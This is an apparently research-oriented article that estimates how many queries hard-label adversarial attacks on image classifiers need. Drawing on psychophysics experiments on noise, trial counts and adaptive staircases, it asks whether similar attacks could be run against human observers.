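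Adversarially trained models should have larger distances. Suppose a network withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 4/255, the largest of which have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. If the values in w are normally distributed, the best such change has an alignment of 0.80, so the boundary must be at least 0.80 × 6.1 ≈ 4.9 away. But training doesn't guarantee this. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) found that a ResNet adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes had a mean boundary distance below the ε used in training.

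The table shows the query counts that the flat-boundary formula gives for these distances. The counts are illustrative and exclude the queries needed to find a starting point on the boundary.

| Boundary distance D | Any change of ℓ2 length 19.4 | Every value changed by ±0.05 | Any change of ℓ2 length 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (standard ResNet-50) | 9 | 14 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 250 | 6,800 |
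| 3 | 5,800 | 9,200 | Needs perfect alignment |
| 4.9 (robust up to 4/255) | 16,000 | 26,000 | Impossible |

With a fixed ℓ2 limit and a fixed D, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. With a fixed ℓ∞ limit, the allowed ℓ2 length ε√n grows as well, so a larger image makes the direction harder to find but also allows a longer step. For small alignments, these two effects cancel and the count becomes about 2.5 × (D/ε)², which rises with n only if D does.

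White-box experiments also suggest that a rough direction is enough. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, tested how many signs of the gradient an attacker must get right. On three networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, getting the signs right for the 30% of input values with the largest gradients was enough to make the network misclassify about 70% of images. Finding all the signs from yes/no answers takes at least one query per sign. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that even if each query returned the exact number of wrong signs, an attacker would need at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries for an input of n values, or about 14,900 for their ImageNet inputs of 268,203 values.

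### Curved boundaries

Real attacks do worse than the flat-boundary formula predicts. With D = 0.12, the formula predicts an ℓ2 distance for the altered image of 1.8 after 1,000 queries, 0.83 after 5,000 and 0.43 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues report median distances of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50. These are about five times the predicted distance after 1,000 queries and about twice the predicted distance after 20,000. RayS needs a median of 296 queries at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, about 20 times the 14 in the table.

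The boundary's curvature probably explains much of the difference. HopSkipJump starts far from the original image, where the direction straight across the boundary may be a poor guide to the part of the boundary nearest that image. As the search gets closer, the directions it finds become more relevant, which would explain why the formula fits better at 20,000 queries than at 1,000.

How the attacker divides the probes between rounds seems to matter little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied the number of probes in each HopSkipJump round by up to five. Each round then reduced the distance more, but the distance after a given total number of queries stayed about the same.

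Curvature also distorts each estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the average estimated direction has an alignment with the true one of at least

1 − 9L²δ²n² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where δ is the length of a probe, S is the margin by which the wrong class beats the original one, ∇S is the gradient of S at the boundary, and L is a limit on how quickly that gradient changes from place to place. For a perfectly flat boundary L can be zero, and the distortion disappears. Otherwise the possible error grows with the square of δn, so the guarantee survives in a larger image only if the probes shrink in proportion to 1/n.

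This is a worst-case bound, and it appears very pessimistic. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used probes about half as long as the distance to the original image, or about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's default length. They chose this length because the results on noise-free classifiers didn't differ significantly from those with the default. This is encouraging for experiments with people, who can't see the default probes. But they tested only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so longer probes may not work as well on images of 150,528 values.

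### Many adversarial directions

The ceiling limits how well an attacker can find one particular direction, but an attack succeeds if it finds any direction that works. An image may have a thousand boundaries nearby, with one or more for each rival class.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound that covers this case. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning method, but doesn't know the classifier's training data. Let p be the best chance of success for a perturbation fixed before any query. Each yes/no answer at most doubles the number of perturbations the attacker can choose between, so after q queries the chance of success is at most 2^q · p. To be nearly certain of success, the attacker therefore needs at least about log₂(1/p) queries.

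For a flat boundary at D = 0.5 that could face in any direction, a fixed change of length 19.4 crosses it with a probability p of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The bound is then 77 queries, about half of the 160 that random probes take. A thousand such boundaries would raise p at most a thousandfold and lower the bound by only ten queries, to 67, because a blind change would still be very unlikely to cross any of them.

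Querying at the boundary takes far fewer queries than blind guessing, because a blind guess almost always fails and the attacker learns almost nothing from it. For a 50% chance of finding a direction with an alignment of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, an attacker needs about 15 trillion random guesses according to a bound by Liu and colleagues, or about 50 million according to a direct calculation with the normal distribution. Random probes at a flat boundary achieve the same alignment with about 49 queries.

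Głuch and Urbanke also show that the number of queries an attacker needs depends on how many different boundaries the classifier could have had, given what the attacker knows, rather than on the number of dimensions. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the classifier gives each point the label of the nearest training example, so every example shapes the boundary near it. The attacker then needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the classifier separates the same data with a straight line instead, two binary searches are enough to find the line, however many training examples there were.

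In another example, the points that the classifier gets wrong form a single cap on a high-dimensional sphere, and the cap could be anywhere. The number of queries needed is then proportional to the number of dimensions, and Głuch and Urbanke give an attack that achieves this. They conjecture that, for classifiers with simple boundaries in general, the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of dimensions. An extra pixel makes an attack harder because it adds to the directions the boundary could face.

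### Gradients at low frequencies

In practice, attackers know something about w before they start. Networks tend to respond most to low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image. Liu and colleagues measured this by adding noise to one frequency band at a time in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The increase in the error measure was largest for the lowest frequencies and shrank unevenly towards the highest on a standard ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network.

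They then generated random changes with the same mix of frequencies as the photograph under attack. On ResNet-50, these changes reached the boundary at a median ℓ2 distance of 26.1, compared with 46.7 for Gaussian noise, and at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341. If the boundary is flat, cutting the ℓ2 distance from 46.7 to 26.1 means the alignment is 1.8 times higher, which would normally take about three times as many queries. Here it takes no extra queries, because the attacker calculates the frequency mix from the image alone.

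However, the photograph's frequencies are only a rough guide to the network's. For ResNet-50, the correlation between the two was above 0.9 in both colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel. For the adversarially trained network, it was 0.70 in brightness and negative in both colour channels.

Prior knowledge of this kind can reduce the number of queries by far more than a factor of 2.2, the most that choosing better queries can achieve. If an attacker knows that w lies within a particular set of k dimensions, k replaces n in both the formula for random probes and the ceiling. For example, with k = 1,000, 1,000 random probes would give an alignment of 0.62, compared with 0.065 in the full space.

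### Bounds for pairwise comparisons

Sign-OPT and ADBA compare two directions to learn which has the nearer boundary, and an experimenter can ask a person for a similar comparison. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies how fast any method can find the lowest point of a function from such comparisons alone. The paper considers comparisons made by people as well as machines, and gives the example of an optician who changes a lens and asks "better or worse?"

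Their results apply to smooth, bowl-shaped functions of n variables. The error after T comparisons is how far the function's value at the chosen point still lies above its minimum. Its lower bound depends on how the comparisons go wrong:

- If each answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, however close the two options are, the error can't fall faster than exp(−cT/n), where c is a constant.
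- If answers become less reliable as the options get closer, progress can be much slower. For normally distributed noise, which corresponds to Thurstone's classic model of human comparisons, the error can't fall faster than √(n/T).

If every answer is correct, T answers distinguish at most 2^T cases, so in n dimensions they can't locate a point more finely than 2^(−T/n) of the initial range. With 150,528 variables, each halving of the uncertainty takes at least 150,528 comparisons. With noise of the second kind, each halving of the error multiplies the total number of comparisons by at least four.

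Jamieson and colleagues also give a method that comes fairly close to these limits. It picks a variable at random, searches along it for the lowest point, and repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. With normally distributed noise, its error falls in proportion to n√(n/T), which is the best possible dependence on T but a factor of n above the lower bound.

These bounds matter less for an attack with a small query budget. They describe how many comparisons it takes to approach the exact minimum when T is large, and 1,000 comparisons is far from large for an image with 150,528 values. An attacker also doesn't need the exact minimum, only a direction that crosses the boundary within ε. Finally, the distance to the boundary may not be a bowl-shaped function of the direction.

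Jamieson and colleagues proved that when a searcher sees the function's actual values with random noise added, the error after T queries in n dimensions still can't fall faster than √(n/T). Score-based access can save a great many queries over hard-label access when the scores are noiseless, but noisy scores can't reduce the error at a faster rate than comparisons as T grows.

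## How many responses one observer gives and how much each one tells

An attack on a person is limited by how many answers the person gives and how much information each answer provides. Psychologists have measured both, though rarely to study attacks.

### A session or two

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 trials from 90 observers. On each trial, the observer saw a distorted picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. Observers averaged about 950 trials each, but the number ranged from 160 to 1,280 depending on the experiment. The total of 90 seems to be the sum of the observers in 17 separate experiments, so anyone who took part in two would have been counted twice and given more responses.

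Other experiments on recognising objects are of similar size. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), 14 observers completed 1,100 trials each, with no time limit on their responses. Elsayed and colleagues showed adversarial images to 38 people, who each completed between 140 and 950 trials. Beginners can complete a few hundred trials in one sitting. In *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, 22 undergraduates each completed 500 trials in a 40-minute session, for $15.

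Observers in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* completed 1,280 trials in 47 minutes, or about 1,600 an hour, excluding breaks and practice. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which used the same timing, observers failed to respond on only 1.91% of trials. *LAION-C* (2025) gave observers more time, with 2.5 seconds to look and two seconds to respond, which allows about 800 trials an hour.

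These counts overstate how many responses an attacker could use, because no observer saw the same image twice in either experiment with 2.2-second trials. An attacker has to show hundreds of altered versions of one picture. An observer who has recognised a cat in one version may keep answering "cat" from memory, whatever the later versions look like.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that the usual attack methods cannot work on human perception because it is "stochastic, sequence dependent and does not provide gradients". A hard-label attack needs no gradients, but it would still have to handle answers that vary at random and depend on earlier trials.

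### Tens of thousands of trials

A thousand trials is a convenient size for an experiment, but people can complete more. Many psychophysicists prefer a small-N design, in which a few people each complete a very large number of trials. Geirhos and colleagues chose this kind of design over crowdsourcing because they could control timing, the screen, viewing distance and distractions in a laboratory.

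In *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks*, each experiment had only five or six participants, who each completed 5,940 trials. The eight observers in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* attended nine one-hour sessions, and one of them, an author, did seven more. In *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*, each observer completed 18,000 trials of detecting striped patterns over 15 sessions of about 75 minutes.

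Neri (2017), in *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes*, collected about 310,000 trials from eight people who didn't know the purpose of the research. Excluding trials with brain recordings, each person gave about 35,000 answers in 50 hours, or 700 an hour. At that rate and the €9 an hour Neri paid, a 20,000-query attack would take about 29 hours and cost about €260.

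Neri's observers saw the same pictures repeatedly, since the experiments used only 447 scenes. But remembering what a scene showed would not have told them the answer, because they had to report whether a small patch lined up with its surroundings. A year later, *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) reported 614,050 trials, with roughly 11,000 to 25,000 per observer in each of five experiments.

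The largest counts per person are much older. Blackwell (1946), in *Contrast thresholds of the human eye*, reported about 450,000 responses to targets slightly brighter or darker than their background. According to Crumey (2014), in *Human Contrast Threshold and Astronomical Visibility*, the project hired 19 women aged 19 to 26 to serve as observers and analyse the data. A session had 320 presentations, and an observer counted as trained only after about 20 sessions. The published data came from observers who had each made 35,000 to 75,000 observations. Those totals must include unpublished responses or apply to only some of the 19, because 19 observers with 35,000 responses each would have given 665,000, more than the 450,000 reported.

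Blackwell and Moldauer (1958), in *Detection Thresholds for Point Sources in the Near Periphery*, collected even more answers: 368,250 from two people, or about 184,000 each. On every trial, a tiny spot of light appeared for a hundredth of a second during one of four two-second intervals. The observer then had eight seconds to press one of four buttons. At 16 seconds a trial, 184,000 trials take about 820 hours, and both observers had already practised for more than 100 hours.

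| Experiment | Trials per observer | Time | Trials per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* | 500 | 40 minutes | 750 |
| *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* | 1,280 per session | 47 minutes per session | 1,600 |
| *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function* | 18,000 | 19 hours | 960 |
| Neri, natural scenes | 35,000 | 50 hours | 700 |
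| Blackwell and Moldauer | 184,000 | 820 hours | 225 |

Paid observers and automated equipment made the largest datasets possible. Blackwell's observers were employees, and Blackwell and Moldauer write that they could not have gathered so much data without equipment that presented the targets and recorded the answers automatically. Experimenters also try to keep observers motivated. Geirhos and colleagues offered a break and showed observers their score after every 80 trials, and paid a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. Neri told observers after each trial whether they were right. An attacker couldn't safely give that feedback, because telling observers that an altered picture is "really" a cat would train them to resist the attack.

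The 184,000 answers in Blackwell and Moldauer's experiment outnumber the 160,000 queries with which Sign-OPT succeeded on 90% of images. But they were spread over 33 positions in the visual field and nine levels of background light, or about 620 answers for each of the 297 combinations. Within each combination, only the brightness of the spot varied, whereas an attacker would also have to search over directions.

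### Bits per answer

In information theory, a bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 2 bits for four and 4 bits for sixteen.

Noise lowers these figures. If a yes/no answer comes out wrong at random with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

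The right-hand column shows how many noise-free answers 950 trials could at best be worth.

| Answers wrong at random | Bits per answer | Value of 950 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 950 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 680 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 500 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 180 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 28 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 7 |

The bottom rows describe an observer looking at an image near their own boundary between two categories, where a hard-label attack makes most of its queries. If they call the image a dog 55% of the time and a cat 45% of the time, a single answer gives almost no information about which side of the boundary it is on. Near 50%, the information per answer shrinks with the square of the distance from 50%, so an image called a dog 55% of the time yields about a quarter as much per answer as one called a dog 60% of the time.

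Offering more categories helps less than log₂ m implies, because an answer carries that many bits only when all m answers are equally likely beforehand. In an attack on a picture of a cat, most answers will be "cat". If 90% are, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 categories, each answer carries at most 0.86 bits on average, even from a noiseless observer. That is more than the 0.47 bits from a choice between "cat" and "not cat" with the same frequencies, but far less than the 4 bits possible with 16 equally likely answers.

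### How often people contradict themselves

Experimenters can estimate an observer's noise with the double-pass method, which presents the same stimuli twice. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that any difference between the answers to identical stimuli must come from inside the observer. If each answer flips independently with probability p, the two agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). A flip rate of 10% gives 82% agreement, and 25% gives 62.5%.

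In the 2018 experiments, Neri used blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new order. He expressed internal noise as a multiple of the variation caused by random differences between the stimuli, and treated values from one fifth to five as plausible. For stimuli that contain no target, an observer at the low end of that range would give the same answer twice about 91% of the time, and one at the high end 51%, where chance is 50%. One of the 22 undergraduates in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* was so inconsistent that the noise estimate was nearly infinite, and the researchers discarded that person's data.

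People also make mistakes on trials that should be easy. Witton and colleagues put the lapse rate of trained adults at under 5%, but report that 350 schoolchildren got an average of 19% of easy trials wrong. At that error rate, even an answer to an easy two-choice question carries at most 0.30 bits of information.

### Getting more from each trial

In *Two choices good, four choices better*, Vancleef, Read and colleagues (2018) asked children which of two or four patches contained a square that stood out in depth. Thirty trials with four patches gave thresholds about as precise as 60 trials with two. Using four patches lowers the guess rate from 0.5 to 0.25, so a correct answer is better evidence that the child saw the square.

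The size of the gain is about what theory predicts. If ψ is the probability of a correct answer, the information that one answer gives about the threshold is proportional to

(slope of ψ)² / (ψ(1 − ψ)).

For a logistic curve without lapses, at the stimulus level where observers are right 75% of the time, each response gives 1.8 times as much Fisher information about the threshold with four options as with two. Vancleef and colleagues cite a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency among adults, and a study in which ten options worked better than two, four, eight or sixteen.

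An attacker would gain less from this, because it helps by reducing lucky guesses in a task that has a right answer. An observer who says whether a picture looks more like a cat or a dog is reporting an impression, so there is no right answer to guess.

*Adaptive comparison matrix* (Motoyoshi, 2020) describes a method that gets several comparisons from one response. The observer sees perhaps eight images and picks the one with the most of some quality, such as gloss, which ranks that image above the other seven. It then disappears, and the observer picks again from the rest, and so on. For the next set, the program is more likely to choose images whose order is still uncertain.

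In simulations, 120 to 150 trials in this format were enough to place 100 stimuli on a scale fairly accurately, whereas comparing every pair once would take 4,950. Observers took an average of 0.44 seconds to pick the pattern with the highest contrast and 1.1 seconds to pick the glossiest object. In the gloss experiment, each observer gave between 450 and 3,000 responses.

An attacker could use the format to test eight directions at once by asking which of eight altered cat photos looks most like a dog. But the saving would probably be smaller than in the simulations. One choice among eight gives at most 3 bits of information, even though it implies seven comparisons. The simulated observer was also fairly reliable, with noise equal to 5% of the scale, and the stimuli were evenly spaced. Motoyoshi notes that people sometimes need five to ten seconds when the options are hard to tell apart,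 as slightly altered copies of one photo would be.

**Confidence ratings.** *Forgetting in visual working memory* estimated internal noise from ratings on four levels of confidence instead of yes/no answers. Ratings help because they show which answers to trust. Suppose an observer is sure of half their answers and gets 5% of those wrong, but gets 45% of the other half wrong, for an overall error rate of 25%. Without ratings, each answer carries 0.19 bits. With one extra judgement of confidence per answer, the average is 0.36 bits, almost twice as much. The gain depends on how well the observer's confidence matches their accuracy.

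The largest reported saving comes from replacing separate trials with continuous tracking. Observers follow a moving target with a finger or a mouse, and the experimenter estimates from their movements how well they see it. According to *Study protocol TransTAM*, five minutes of tracking faint blobs gives thresholds as good as about an hour and a half of two-choice trials, an 18-fold saving. In *Perceptual consequences of interocular differences in the duration of temporal integration*, each condition took 20 runs of 11 seconds, or less than four minutes of tracking. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* contrasts tracking with the hundreds of brief presentations and yes/no responses in a traditional experiment.

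Tracking requires a target whose position a hand can follow, which a picture's resemblance to a dog doesn't provide. Observers could move a slider while a picture gradually changes, but that would turn the task into a rating, and Motoyoshi warns that people's use of a rating scale easily drifts during an experiment.

### What free descriptions miss

The wording of the question can decide whether an experiment finds anything. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied adversarial speech, voice commands that a computer has distorted so that speech-recognition software still recognizes them but people hear only noise. In earlier research, none of the listeners who tried to transcribe such clips succeeded, and the researchers concluded that 0% had understood them.

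Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and replaced transcription with two-choice questions. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments, in which guessing would give 50% correct:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
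| The same, with the two words hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The fourth experiment addressed the worry that seeing "milk" and "medicine" on the screen had helped people hear the phrase. Even on trials where listeners played the clip only once, and so heard it before seeing either word, they were right 69.8% of the time. The sums were a stricter test because mishearing any one word would usually give a wrong answer.

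At these average accuracies, an answer provides only about 0.04 to 0.13 bits of information. That is still more than the transcriptions provided, and it adds up over many trials.

Blackwell's observers had shown a similar gap between performance and awareness. According to Crumey, they generally felt confident they had seen a target only when its contrast was high enough for them to detect it at least 90% of the time, which was 1.62 times the contrast at the 50% threshold.

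An observer asked to name an altered picture of a cat may therefore say "cat" every time, and the attacker will learn nothing, even if some versions look slightly more like a dog. Asking which of two versions looks more like a dog could reveal the difference and show the attacker where to search next, but the attacker would still need naming trials to find out whether people had stopped seeing a cat. Lepori and Firestone point out that a listener can pick the more speech-like of two clips without thinking that either is speech, which is why their second experiment used single clips.

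## What adaptive staircases save and what they leave unsolved

The simplest way to measure a threshold is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter picks several stimulus strengths in advance, presents each one many times and fits a psychometric function to the responses. Many of these trials yield little information, because the stimulus is so strong that the observer is almost always right or so weak that they can only guess. Adaptive procedures use earlier responses to keep the stimulus near the threshold.

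### The two-down one-up staircase

A staircase raises or lowers the stimulus strength one step at a time. Under the common two-down one-up rule, the experimenter makes the stimulus weaker after two right answers in a row and stronger after every wrong answer. In this invented run, the strength starts at 20 and each step is 4:

| Trials | Strength | Answers | Next strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20 | Right, right | 16 |
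| 3–4 | 16 | Right, right | 12 |
| 5–6 | 12 | Right, wrong | 16 |
| 7–8 | 16 | Right, right | 12 |
| 9–10 | 12 | Right, right | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | Wrong | 12 |
| 12–13 | 12 | Right, wrong | 16 |
| 14–15 | 16 | Right, right | 12 |
| 16 | 12 | Wrong | 16 |

The staircase changed direction five times, at 12, 16, 8, 16 and 12. The average of these reversals, 12.8, is the threshold estimate.

Under this rule, the staircase settles at the point on the psychometric function where the observer is right about 70.7% of the time, as *PSYCHOACOUSTICS* explains. If the observer is right with probability p, the next step is down with probability p² and up with probability 1 − p². The two are equal when p² = ½, so p ≈ 0.707. The staircase tends to go down when the stimulus is stronger than at this point and up when it is weaker, so it hovers around it.

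The method is still in everyday use. In *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*, each participant completed 100 trials under this rule, and the researchers averaged the strength over the last 40. Researchers have suggested many refinements, but according to *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* these have changed everyday laboratory work little.

An attacker who asks a person "cat or dog?" has no right answers to count, so they would move the picture one step away from the original cat after each "cat" and one step back after each "dog". This even simpler rule, a one-up one-down staircase, settles around the point where the two answers are equally likely, which is the human counterpart of the decision boundary.

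### QUEST, Psi and QUEST+

A staircase chooses the next stimulus from the last one or two answers, whereas Bayesian procedures use all the answers so far. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every psychometric function the observer might have. Before any data come in, the experimenter can treat all these candidate curves as equally likely. Livesey and Livesey (2016), in *Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the Stop-Signal Task*, describe how one such procedure, Psi, handles each trial:

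1. For every stimulus it could present, the program calculates how much uncertainty about the curve would remain after each possible answer. It averages these amounts, weighting each by the probability of that answer.
2. It presents the stimulus with the lowest expected uncertainty.
3. It multiplies the probability of each candidate curve by the chance of the observer's actual answer under that curve, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

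The most informative stimulus is often somewhat above or below the threshold, because Psi also estimates the slope of the curve. The program must also allow for lapses, since otherwise a single slip on an easy trial can badly distort the estimate. Livesey and Livesey assumed an error rate of 4%.

QUEST, an older procedure, estimates only the threshold and treats the slope as known. QUEST+ extends Psi to more than two possible answers and to stimuli that vary in several ways. Newer methods, such as those in *ALINE* (2025) and *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), train a neural network in advance to choose the stimuli. Their psychometric tests still vary only stimulus strength and estimate up to four parameters: the threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate.

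### Trials per threshold

*Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) measured the same people's thresholds with three procedures to see how much these methods save in practice. About 20 people took part in each of three tasks: judging the size of a disc, the tilt of a striped patch, and which of two patches appeared first. The staircase procedure interleaved three one-up one-down runs.

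| Task | QUEST+ trials | Staircase trials (mean) | Constant-stimuli trials | Correlation between QUEST+ and constant-stimuli thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 64 | 76 | 184 | 0.85 |
| Tilt | 64 | 108 | 184 | 0.69 |
| Order in time | 64 | 115 | 180 | 0.25 |

QUEST+ used about a third of the trials, and average thresholds did not differ significantly between procedures. The procedures agreed less well about individuals, and for order in time the correlation was not statistically significant. The limit of 64 trials was fixed, based on earlier simulations, so fewer might have been enough for the easier tasks.

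Psi can be faster still. Livesey and Livesey report reliable estimates after 20 to 30 trials in a task that measures how quickly people can cancel an action, although only about a quarter of the trials in such tasks contribute to the estimate. They also cite earlier work in which 30 two-choice trials were enough to estimate a sensory threshold.

Statistical models can reduce the number of trials needed per person a little further by using data from the rest of the group. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026) simulates 200 people with ten response times each. Pulling each person's average slightly towards the group average reduced the typical error from 71 to 60 milliseconds, about as much as 40% more trials would have.

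Forty trials per threshold is therefore a reasonable round figure, about a fifth of the number used with the method of constant stimuli in Paire and colleagues' experiments.

### A binary search that tolerates wrong answers

Staircases and binary searches both find where the answer changes along a line. But an ordinary binary search permanently discards part of the line after every answer, so one wrong answer can ruin the result. A wrong answer moves a staircase only one step in the wrong direction, and later answers bring it back.

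Bayesian procedures make the connection exact. Suppose the line from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog is divided into eight equal sections, one of which contains the boundary, and the observer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The attacker first shows the picture at the midpoint, and the observer says "cat". The attacker then shows the picture between sections 6 and 7, which splits the probability almost in half, and the observer says "dog".

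| Probability that the boundary is in each section | Sections 1–4 | Sections 5–6 | Sections 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| After "cat" | 2.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| After "dog" | 4.2% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

If the observer never made mistakes, the same two answers would leave sections 5 and 6 at 50% each and rule out the rest, as in a binary search. Allowing for mistakes keeps a combined probability of 25% on the other six sections, so the search can still recover if one of the answers was wrong.

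Noise makes the search longer but still feasible. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) shows that the number of answers needed to find the boundary among N positions is about log₂ N divided by the number of bits each answer carries. For 1,000 positions, that is 10 answers if none are wrong, 19 if 10% are wrong and 53 if 25% are wrong.

These figures assume a constant error rate, but people's answers become less reliable in the range near the boundary. Once the search reaches that range, halving the remaining error takes four times as many trials. One just-noticeable difference (JND) is here the distance between the points where the observer says "dog" 50% and 75% of the time. For a logistic curve without lapses, 40 ideally placed trials locate the boundary with a standard error of 0.29 JND, and 160 trials reduce this to 0.14 JND.

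### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built this kind of search into PopSkipJump, a hard-label attack that follows the same loop as HopSkipJump but allows for noisy answers at every stage. Along each search line, it assumes the S-shaped curve described earlier, with centre z, steepness s and error rate e.

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker starts with equal probabilities for a grid of values of z, s and e. Before each query, they calculate the mutual information between the answer and these three numbers for every point on the line. This is the expected drop in uncertainty, so the rule is the same as Psi's. The attacker queries the most informative point and updates the probabilities.
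2. **Decide when to stop.** A better estimate of the boundary reduces the number of random probes needed in the next stage. The attacker checks regularly, typically after every ten queries, and stops when further queries along the line would save fewer probes than they cost.
3. **Estimate a direction.** The attacker queries random changes around the estimated centre of the curve. They use enough probes to expect the same alignment as HopSkipJump would reach with noise-free answers.
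4. **Take a step.** HopSkipJump checks that each step ends at an image with the wrong label, but a reliable check is expensive when answers are noisy. PopSkipJump skips it and makes the next search interval 1.5 times as long.

The test used 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers replaced either 5% or 10% of the network's labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median perturbation, measured as the ℓ2 distance to the boundary divided by the square root of the number of pixels, with the median number of queries in brackets.

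| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (14,270) | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) |
| 5% | 0.006 (17,856) | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) |
| 10% | 0.006 (17,931) | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) |

When 5% of answers were random, HopSkipJump's perturbations became almost four times as large and the Boundary Attack's about 34 times as large. PopSkipJump kept its perturbations the same size by using 25% more queries.

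HopSkipJump's binary search is fragile because it depends on every answer being correct. For images of this size it takes about 15 halvings, so if each answer is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 54%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer lowers this to about 10%, but triples the number of queries. Repetition helps much less when a person is judging images near the boundary, because the majority of three answers is then still close to chance.

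However, the noisy line search uses only a small share of an attack's queries. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests at high noise levels, estimating directions took at least 100 times as many, so even if staircases eliminated the line-search queries, the total would fall by only about 1%. At the highest noise levels, an attack on a single image could take a million queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the feasibility of attacks on people will depend greatly on how noisy their answers are.

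### What noisy answers are worth

PopSkipJump calculates the number of probes from a formula. For an image of n values and a desired alignment c, it is

q ≈ ((n − 1) / a²) · c² / (1 − c²).

The number a measures how closely the answers follow the boundary. It is the average of y·δ, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and δ is how far a probe moves the image across the boundary, divided by the typical size of that movement. With noise-free answers at a flat boundary, a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which gives the earlier formula for random probes.

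If each answer flips at random with probability ν, a correct answer adds to the estimate in the right direction and a flipped one subtracts the same amount. The average contribution is therefore multiplied by (1 − ν) − ν = 1 − 2ν. The sideways contributions don't shrink, because they were already random. Since a appears squared in the formula, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many answers.

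This gives an exchange rate between noisy and clean answers:

| Answers flipped | Clean answers that 1,000 noisy ones are worth | Alignment from 1,000 noisy answers, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 810 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 640 | 0.052 |
| 25% | 250 | 0.032 |
| 40% | 40 | 0.013 |
| 45% | 10 | 0.007 |

The MNIST results partly support the formula. At 5% it predicts 23% more probes, close to the 25% increase in queries. At 10% it predicts 56% more, but queries rose only 26%. One possible reason is that the attack's grid contained only two values for the error rate. Another is that a random label often replaced one wrong label with another, which does no harm in an untargeted attack.

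Noise also reduces the share of queries that can be saved by choosing them well. With clean answers, random probing needs up to 2.2 times as many queries as the best conceivable strategy. That calculation counts one bit of information per answer. Using the information in a very noisy answer instead lowers the factor to π/2, or about 1.6.

A person's error rate depends on how far each probe moves the image. Under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula for a gradual curve, probes that typically move the image one just-noticeable difference (JND) across the boundary require 2.8 times as many answers as they would with a noise-free observer. The factor is about 250 if they move it only a tenth of a JND.

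Random probes on large images are likely to be weak in this sense. A probe that randomly changes every colour value by ±0.05 has an ℓ2 length of 19.4, but it moves the image only about 0.05 towards or away from a flat boundary. Suppose, using made-up values, that a person's boundary distance were 3 and their JND 0.3. The probe would move the image by a sixth of a JND, and the attacker would need about 90 times as many answers, as if 45% of them were wrong. With a flat boundary at this distance, an attack that needs 5,800 queries to a noise-free classifier would need about half a million to this person.

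### Twenty-five directions out of 150,528

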